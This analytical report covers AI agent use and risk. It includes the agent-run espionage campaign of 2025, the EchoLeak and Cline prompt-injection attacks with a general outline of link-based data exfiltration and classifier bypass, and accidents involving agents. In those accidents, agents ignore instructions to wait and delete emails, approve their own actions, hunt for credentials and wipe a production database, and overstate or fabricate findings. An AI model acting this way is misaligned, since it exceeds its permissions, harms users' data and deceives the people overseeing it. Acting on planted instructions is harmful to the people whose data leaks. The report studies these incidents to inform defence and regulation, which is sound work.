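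By Stein's definitions nearly all of this would involve action tools, but most of it was mundane. Helping with course exercises was the most common of 90 tasks, at 9% of requests, followed by summarising research and creating or editing documents, at 7% each. Searches for products and for research each made up 6%. In Yang and colleagues' data, 55% of requests were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. People evidently read, compare and summarise with tools that could do almost anything, so the growth in action tools overstates the growth in consequential actions.

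Some requests were more consequential. Managing accounts, which includes logging in and changing settings, made up 7% of the total, and the classification has separate entries for sending email, making purchases, and buying or selling stocks. Yang and colleagues illustrate email management with a request to unsubscribe the user from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. This seemingly minor request is a bulk action that depends on the agent's judgment of what counts as promotional, and the user may not notice a mistake until an expected message fails to arrive.

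Yang and colleagues excluded business and government accounts, people who had opted out of having their data retained for training, and anything done in the browser's private mode. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove many of the settings where serious uses would occur. The classifier matched a reference set of 1,000 requests on 81% of tasks, which is good enough for a category with a 9% share but less reassuring for a rare one such as trading stocks. The researchers studied who uses the agent, how intensively and for what, and did not set out to measure supervision.

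### Servers that handle payments

Stein looked at payments in more detail, as an example of how a regulator might use this kind of monitoring. Claude graded each server from 0 to 4. Level 1 servers can only show information, such as an invoice or a payment history. Level 2 servers can create a request or a link for somebody else to pay. Level 3 servers make payments through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and level 4 servers make them directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency. The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

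Stein describes these as servers that can execute payments, but the caption of the chart that shows them refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include servers at the two lower levels. If it does, fewer of them can move money. Six people checked the grades and agreed with Claude 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

The increase is about 34-fold, close to the growth in public tools of all kinds, which rose 36-fold over the same 13 months, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it gives no sign that developers were turning towards payments in particular.

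Payments deserve close attention because some are hard to reverse. Customers can often dispute a mistaken bank or card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. According to Stein's summary, cryptocurrency tools are notably concentrated among the payment servers. Stein says financial regulators worry that agents will make riskier transactions on a larger scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them.

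The monitoring is part of a continuing collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Its main advantage is speed. A developer put a tool for using Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet on GitHub in January 2025, an official one followed in April, and Coinbase announced its wallet for agents on its website in the middle of the year. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added one to their products. Stein expects interviews and surveys to detect such developments months or a year late, but they can cover private tools, especially if a regulator can oblige firms to answer. Providers' logs are more precise, though Stein thinks providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses.

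Stein therefore proposes using public tools to decide which areas to investigate, and surveys and logs to investigate them thoroughly. To watch for the risk of many agents withdrawing money at the same time, the next step would be to track agents' share of all transactions, whether those transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and how closely they are correlated. Nobody has yet worked out what concentration of agents' transfers would be dangerous.

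Published tools may stop providing this early warning. AI coding agents visibly helped developers with 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% by February 2026. As tools become easier to write, the number published becomes a weaker sign of how many people want them. Stein acknowledges that if agents start writing their own tools as needed, there may be no published tools to count.

### Tools that do a whole task

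By contrast, a larger count found that only 2.6% of tools, or about 18,000, perform a recorded work task from end to end. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models, covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 MCP servers, collected from seven public directories in May 2026.

Much of the fourfold increase in the tool count between February and May comes from a broader search. Cohere used more directories than Stein, who also required at least one star on GitHub.

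The two studies also use the same list of occupational tasks differently. Stein had Claude choose the closest task for every tool, and it found one for nearly all of them. Cohere also looked for the closest task but then had a model decide whether the tool carries it out. Tools that only inform a person failed this test, as did tools that handle one step of something a person still coordinates. For instance, O\*NET lists "maintain configuration control" as a task, and Cohere found dozens of tools that each do a small part of it. Those tools count as software work in Stein's figures but don't contribute to the 2.6%.

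Whether a tool completes a task is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. Sending an email, deleting a file or approving a transfer is rarely a whole task in a job description, though each can do harm. An agent can also combine several such tools to finish a task that none of them could do alone. Cohere's figure was meant to help economists see which work is being handed over to machines, and it isn't evidence that 97% of tools are harmless.

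Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor because private tools are missing and, it says, the count can miss tools but not overcount them. The number of tools that perform whole tasks is a floor as long as the model didn't pass tools that should have failed, but the percentage may not be. Including private tools would raise the percentage only if they passed the test more often than public ones. Cohere considers this plausible because companies build private tools for the kind of back-office work that O\*NET describes.

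Cohere's data are more useful for interpreting the shortage of high-stakes tools. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no matching tools. What developers had built followed experts' judgments of what is technically feasible, and was unrelated to what workers said they wanted to automate. Specialised work seemed harder to automate where it is physical or involves dealing with people, and easier where experts already do it through software. Many high-stakes jobs are physical, so the shortage of tools for them may have nothing to do with caution. High-stakes jobs that people do at a computer shouldn't be expected to stay free of agents.

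Cohere also sorted the tools that failed the test and found that a substantial share exist only so that agents can operate. Some register agents, for example, or help them find one another. No human occupation includes this work, but Stein's method had to assign such tools to one, presumably in computing, which may have inflated the share for software.

### How the unit changes the picture

Finance has a much larger share in surveys of builders than in tool calls or downloads. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, from July to October 2025, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. The main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot, and leave out prototypes and research projects. Respondents could skip any question, so most results cover fewer than 86 systems. The table compares the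 answers about domain, which cover 69 systems, with the other sources.

| Source | What it counts | Software or technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API study | Tool calls | Nearly 50% | A few percent at most |
| Stein | Published tools | 67% | 18%, with business management and customer service |
| Stein | Server downloads | 90% | 5%, with business management and customer service |
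| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems, in one or more domains each | 48% | 44% |
| Yang and colleagues | Agentic requests, by the user's occupation | 30% | 9% |

These figures are compatible. Coding agents make many calls per deployment, so finance can account for a large share of deployments but a small share of calls. Pan and colleagues also allowed a system to belong to several domains, so an agent that maintains a bank's software would count under both technology and finance.

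Still, 44% is probably too high for the world at large. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents at events about agents, through an online course and through professional networks, and they warn that the sample probably leans towards their own contacts. Four of the researchers work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. Even a much lower figure would suggest that agents are commonly deployed in finance, which would be hard to guess from finance's share of Anthropic's tool calls.

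The Comet row needs care for a different reason, since it gives users' occupations rather than what they asked for. A programmer who has the agent compare shoes is counted under technology. Yang and colleagues also sorted requests by subject, and programming wasn't among the most common categories, the smallest of which had 7%. Software's share of this agent's work could therefore be 30% if measured by occupation, or well under 10% if measured by subject.

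Software's large share isn't peculiar to Anthropic's customers. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Programming accounted for 58% of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) in that study. However, this figure includes ordinary conversations as well as agents' work, and longer texts count for more.

Findings from one company's logs also depend on whose use they record. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's agent Codex, separates individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own employees. An average over all three groups would not describe any of them very well. The employees have no limits on how much they use AI and know the models well, so the researchers treat them as a preview of what agent use may look like with few constraints, not as typical users.

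### What builders say about supervision

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence of how companies limit their agents. Of the 60 deployed systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran for no more than about 10 steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than 5. Prototypes and research systems had looser limits. In the interviews, 16 of 20 teams said their agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. An agent for insurance claims, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, and had freedom only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox.

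This agrees with the share of Anthropic's tool calls that appeared to have a human involved, and it comes from people who know how their systems work, whereas Anthropic's figure was inferred by a model from the traffic. But with 60 answers, chance could move the 68% by about 12 points in either direction, even if the sample had been random. Builders also have some reason to describe their systems as well controlled. And a limit on steps restricts how long an agent runs but not what it does, so within ten steps an agent could still make a payment and email the receipt to the wrong customer.

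A human in the process also does not necessarily see an action before it happens. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of systems depend on human evaluation, based on answers about only 31 systems. Human evaluation here means checking whether the agent's output is correct, which people may do during development or after the event. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had agents that could work in the background, and some ran batches overnight. Checking the results in the morning is adequate for a report but too late for an action that nobody can undo.

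Six of the 20 teams dealt with this by making their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's systems, writes a report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three other teams used sandboxes, including one whose agent rewrites old code in a copy of the system and merges the result only after software has checked it. Teams also told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and somebody is on hand to correct them. In the survey, employees were the main users of 52% of the deployed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%.

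Information is still at risk, as with a read-only inbox agent. In the survey, 69% of systems (20 of the 29 with answers) retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and about two-thirds took input from users in real time. An agent that does both is a natural target for prompt injection. The healthcare team that discussed privacy relied on ordinary data-handling practices and a contract that bars the model's provider from training on patients' records, but neither would stop a hijacked agent from revealing those records. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

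Builders worried more about technical performance, such as reliability, than about security. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance as their biggest challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the agents were then used by employees, with people checking the output. They expect security to become more pressing as companies deploy agents in higher-stakes settings outside the firm. Their evidence dates from 2025, and they don't offer it as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is. The 10-step limit is probably the most out-of-date finding, because the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in the three months after the survey closed.

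## The reported espionage campaign of 2025 and what came after it

Spies don't disclose the agents they build, and they have good reason to make their traffic look like ordinary work. Outsiders therefore learn about agents in espionage mostly from reports that AI companies and security firms publish after catching someone. The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

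Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage counted targets as breaches, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which describes breaches of at least 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

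Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets suited the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though such a schedule is easy to imitate. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

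### Who did what

The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, assigned them to several instances of Claude, and tracked the results over days. MCP servers connected the agents to security tools, most of them open-source programs that legitimate testers also use. Many of the jobs looked legitimate on their own, as in the emergent misuse that Sun and colleagues describe.

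The table summarises how Anthropic described the division of labour.

| Phase | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction and reviewed the results |
| Finding weaknesses | Found and tested flaws, then wrote up the results | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
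| Moving through a network | Collected login details and worked out what each could open | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Apparently passed their access on to other teams |

In its shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per "hacking campaign", its term for the attack on a single target. In one example from the full report, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes. By contrast, most of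 the deployed business systems in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for no more than about ten steps before someone had to intervene.

The approvals came just before the steps with the most serious consequences, where a careful company would also put them, but they protected the operation rather than its victims. This campaign would have counted as having a human in the loop under the measure in Anthropic's February 2026 study, so a high share of supervised calls is not evidence that the calls are benign.

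Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

It is not clear what Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% is a percentage of. In the full report, it refers to "tactical work", while the human share is 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the shorter post, it refers to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Including that work would lower the agents' share, perhaps by a lot. Counting only the hours in Anthropic's two examples would raise it, since people account for only about 3 to 5% of the time if the low ends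 of the ranges are compared with each other, and the high ends with each other. Shares of time or effort also don't measure how much a decision matters; choosing a government agency as the target, for example, may take a minute.

Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. A person couldn't type them that fast, but a simple script could send them, and hackers used automated scanners long before they had language models. The pace is therefore evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish how much of the activity came from the model's own choices. Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a user. This is better evidence of what the model was doing, but it can't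 be converted into a percentage either.

Anthropic also corrected the pace it had reported. It first wrote that the agents had made "thousands of requests per second" and changed this a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The corrected rate still supports the basic claim of automation. But the original error greatly exaggerated one of the main pieces of evidence for autonomy, and it did not reassure people who already thought Anthropic was overselling the case.

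One doubter, Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote on LinkedIn that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Anthropic's account of the phases shows where people had to give approval, but not how often they sent the agents back to redo something.

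Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This is the closest Anthropic came to saying how much the agents added, but it is one person's estimate, and it doesn't compare the agents with people who already have good automated tools, as Easterly asked. That comparison can't be made from the logs of a single campaign, because they record only what happened with the agents.

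*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut Anthropic's claim to have found dangerous new capabilities. I don't think the success rate is enough to undercut that claim. If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers broke into about one target in seven, and nobody has said how often a human team would have broken into the same technology companies and government agencies. A low success rate also matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time.

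### The missing indicators

Many security practitioners were more annoyed that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Investigators who report an intrusion usually publish them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can look for the same traces in their own records to find out whether they were victims too.

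Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable with existing products. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it.

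The reply is reasonable for protecting those organisations, but it doesn't help a small chemical company without such an agreement or let the public check the story. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is less damaging, because Anthropic never claimed the techniques were new. It stressed that the group relied on common tools and put its effort into connecting them.

Others have since repeated Anthropic's account, which makes the case look better confirmed than it is. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* and attributes it, a little more cautiously than Anthropic, to a "likely China nexus" group. But MITRE's entries on the techniques cite Anthropic's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

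The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likewise analysed Anthropic's account without investigating the intrusions itself. Its paper *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* judged that this appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a test. Earlier evaluations had found only limited abilities of this kind, or had demonstrated them on practice networks. The institute nevertheless called the agent "semi-autonomous" and said the operation's impact was unknown. It added that Claude Code couldn't have done the work without the custom framework, and that good security would still have helped because such agents exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords.

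That seems the fairest reading of the case to me. Even if the true figure were 60%, agents would have done a large part of the work in several real intrusions. The exact percentage matters more for predicting how many such campaigns one team could run.

### What a threat report can prove

A model provider is unusually well placed to show that someone used an agent for an attack and how they organised it, because it has the operators' instructions and the agents' tool calls. A victim may see only intrusions and never learn that a model was involved. However, the provider may not know what the attackers did with the stolen data or with other companies' models. Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only Claude, but thought the campaign "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models. That was a plausible guess, but the report could not confirm it.

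A threat report also cannot show how common such attacks are, because it covers only the operations that the company caught and chose to write about. If next year's report contains twice as many, attackers may have become busier, or the company may have hired more investigators. Providers also have mixed incentives when they report misuse. Having a product used for espionage is embarrassing, but the story also advertises the product's capabilities, and Anthropic ended its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. Evidence from other companies and from victims is therefore especially valuable.

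### The 2026 cases

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the operating model it had described in November 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". In its new cases, suspected state spies, criminals and a politically motivated individual deliberately used agents to carry out attacks. The cases do not include incidents in which agents broke into systems during testing.

Attackers no longer have to build the framework themselves, which may be the most important change. Anthropic found that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of it, and that several of the operations used one of these or a derivative. In 2025, the need for a custom framework was a good reason to expect that only well-resourced groups could run such campaigns, but that reason is now much weaker.

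One French-speaking hacktivist, for example, targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, though a political party's website is presumably easier to break into than a large technology company. The hacktivist also combined the stolen records with data from earlier breaches to build a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The harm fell mostly on people who had no dealings with the agent or its user.

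In other cases, a few operators reached many victims. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates, part of a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then took credentials for more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

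Anthropic linked another espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that security researchers associate with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and AI agents modified its malicious software whenever security products detected it. The attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

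These cases also make it less convincing that GTG-1002 used Claude in order to be noticed. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to send Washington a message, because she thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones. She may still be right, but Russian spies, criminals and a lone activist have since used Claude too, and some of them ran it on stolen accounts that hid their activity among the owners' legitimate requests. Perhaps attackers, like other users, choose Claude because it works well.

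People's involvement varied widely. In the Russian operation, a person made each targeting decision. In several others, groups of agents worked against many victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Anthropic observed that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them and were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the findings.

More autonomy did not reliably mean more harm. One group of Chinese-speaking operators had a fleet of 13 agents that ran on a schedule without human involvement, but it collected publicly accessible material, such as military doctrine and contract postings. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Anthropic's scores for ordinary traffic had shown a similarly weak link between autonomy and risk.

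Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several of the cases this time, which answers part of the earlier criticism. It noted that Microsoft had separately described the method the Russian group used to reach hotel guests. Microsoft's description makes the intrusion more credible but doesn't confirm how much of the work the agents did.

### Evidence from Google

Google can supply some of the outside evidence that the 2025 case lacked, because it can see the traffic to its own models and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Its threat intelligence group publishes regular reports, and those from 2026 describe a fairly quick change.

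In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development. The May edition reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between tools on their own as they looked for weaknesses. But Google wrote that attackers, like other users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting.

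Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports on the September edition, which includes a case that Mandiant investigated. An attacker who had compromised one organisation's cloud systems took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' login details, using a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. But Google wrote that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

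That seems to contradict Anthropic, which in the same month described operations that ran autonomously for days. Much of the difference probably comes from the word "fully". In the operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so Google might not have counted them as fully autonomous. The companies also have different evidence, since Google cannot inspect Claude's traffic and Anthropic's business isn't investigating victims' networks.

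Google had moved closer to Anthropic's position by November, when Google subtitled its next edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google had identified a framework that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, and had associated it with activity against French websites. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had expected something close to this a year earlier.

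### Whether agent-run intrusion is still exceptional

Intrusions run by AI agents are no longer new. Anthropic and Google have each documented several, involving different models and very different attackers. It is harder to say whether they are rare, because neither company has published what share of agent use, or even of malicious use, consists of real intrusions.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, usually malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between systems inside a victim's network, which is one of the clearest signs that an agent is taking part in a live intrusion. GTG-1002 did this and received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many different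 techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in that its agents carried out the techniques in sequence.

The 6.5% isn't an estimate of how common agent-run intrusion is among all attackers, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, one operation can use several accounts, and an agent can attack a system without moving further through the network. Still, the figure suggests that up to early 2026 most of the malicious users Anthropic caught were using AI to prepare attacks rather than having agents carry them out inside a network, which agrees with what Google reported in May.

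The share of higher-risk accounts seems to be growing. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study period and 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also found more accounts using Claude for work that implies the attacker is already inside a network. Both companies' later reports are consistent with this shift.

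Agent-run intrusion is therefore probably still a small part of malicious use and a tiny part of all agent use, which fits Anthropic's description of risky uses as "not yet at scale". The description fits the number of victims less well, since one criminal group could take data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single supplier.

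## Serious failures in email and other everyday tasks

An agent can also cause serious harm during an ordinary task, even when no attacker is involved and the user means well. Sorting email seems to be one of the least harmful of these tasks, and in Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude gave agents that monitor inboxes an average risk score of 1.7 out of 10. That month, Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and it began deleting them.

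Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Her agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that people adopted it rapidly after its release in November 2025, and that it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

### Yue's two inboxes

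According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked the agent what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. She thinks it failed on her real inbox because that inbox was much larger.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes that the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, she could not have found the problem with the toy inbox, however many weeks she ran it, because it was too small to trigger compaction.

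Yue's screenshots, described in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, show the agent saying it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. She told it not to, but it carried on. PC Gamer points out that she told it to stop in several ways but never sent the single word "stop", which, according to a reply on X, would have made OpenClaw abort the task. Such a command is not much use to someone who doesn't know the exact wording. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

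Reports disagree about how many emails Yue lost. The agent told her afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the number at over 200. The Tom's Hardware headline, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, implies that she lost everything, and The Indian Express refers to "all her emails" in one place and "large portions" of the inbox in another. The agent's wording suggests a smaller loss than the headlines do, because archiving an email doesn't delete it and most email services keep trashed messages for a while. Yue may therefore have been able to recover most or all of them.

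These reports all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, though it is hard to see why an alignment director would invent a story that embarrassed her. Her explanation is less certain than the event. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

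The agent's apology also doesn't settle whether compaction had removed Yue's instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent answered that it did and had violated it. This seems to show that the instruction survived, but her question had just restated the rule, so a model could have given the same answer even if the summary had left it out.

### Recreating the failure

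Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by building a similar inbox. It held 460 emails, enough to trigger compaction partway through the task. Most came from a public archive of messages by employees of the energy company Enron. The researchers told an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. A scripted user then kept encouraging it to continue but never approved a deletion.

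The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of them. Only 25 sessions resumed from a summary that still contained the rule. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule. Because the 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries, they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would, but the difference is large.

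These results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't prove it. They also suggest that losing the rule doesn't fully explain the deletions, because the agent deleted nothing in most sessions where the rule disappeared. Even when the scripted user restated the rule right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

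In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern in seven other models, using rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule while it was visible to them, but did so in 30% of trials after compaction. Compaction didn't change how often the models broke rules in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised violations of users' standing instructions by 50 percentage points. Yue gave her rule in the chat. Chen compressed the history aggressively, so 30% isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

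Chen eliminated the violations by reinserting the rule after every compaction, whereas Wang and colleagues only reduced them by restating it. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and tasks. In both studies, the agent could still make deletions. Wang and colleagues' deletion tool had no separate approval step, which would have blocked the deletions regardless of what the summary contained.

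### Why an inbox is a sensitive place for an agent

An inbox contains private data, and anyone can add text to it by sending an email. An agent that can read the inbox and send messages has everything an attacker needs to steal that data through prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Krebs on Security cites, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

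Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent with access to someone's inbox may be able to get into their other accounts. This makes it hard to judge the stakes from the inbox alone.

Ordinary consumers, not just enthusiasts, now face these choices. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) warns readers of the technology site Engadget that letting Claude send emails without their approval could create problems. That is good advice, but an assistant can leak data even if it never sends an email.

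### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could exploit the flaw by sending one email to someone at a company using Copilot. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

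The attack depended on how Copilot answers a question: it retrieves material that seems relevant, which could include the attacker's email alongside confidential documents. The email contained instructions written for the assistant. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the general method, which he had already seen in a dozen products. The instructions make the assistant find private data and put it into the address of a web link to the attacker's server. Opening the link delivers the data, because the server records each address requested from it. In simpler versions the user has to click the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

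Microsoft had defences, but the attack chained several bypasses together to get past them, according to Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*. One bypass evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection, and another got round its removal of links. An assistant that can only read and answer may therefore still be able to pass information on, if the program that displays its answers can contact other websites. Someone checking only the assistant's list of tools could easily overlook this.

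Nobody has shown that EchoLeak harmed a customer. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. It also reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how bad an attack could be. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that companies were using. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so it was open for at least several months. The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for a deleted database, since a company may not notice that someone has copied its data.

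A similar attack on a different kind of triage did affect real users. Cline, an AI coding assistant, had an agent that sorted problem reports, which anyone could submit on GitHub. Krebs on Security, citing the security firm grith.ai, reports that on 28 January 2026 an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Like an email agent, Cline's agent read and sorted messages from strangers, but the consequences were much larger because the attacker could get from it to software that many other people installed automatically. Prompt injection alone wasn't enough, so the weaknesses in Cline's release process were partly to blame.

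### Two deleted databases

Some of the most expensive accidents have involved business records. PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its entire production database, which the live service depends on. A single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

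Two secondary accounts, DEV Community's *9 Seconds* and Knowledge Space's *AI Agent Production Disasters*, agree that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It wasn't supposed to be working on the live system. Knowledge Space adds that the agent's login details didn't match, so it searched the company's code for others and found a Railway access token with broad permissions. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. The token did not enforce those instructions.

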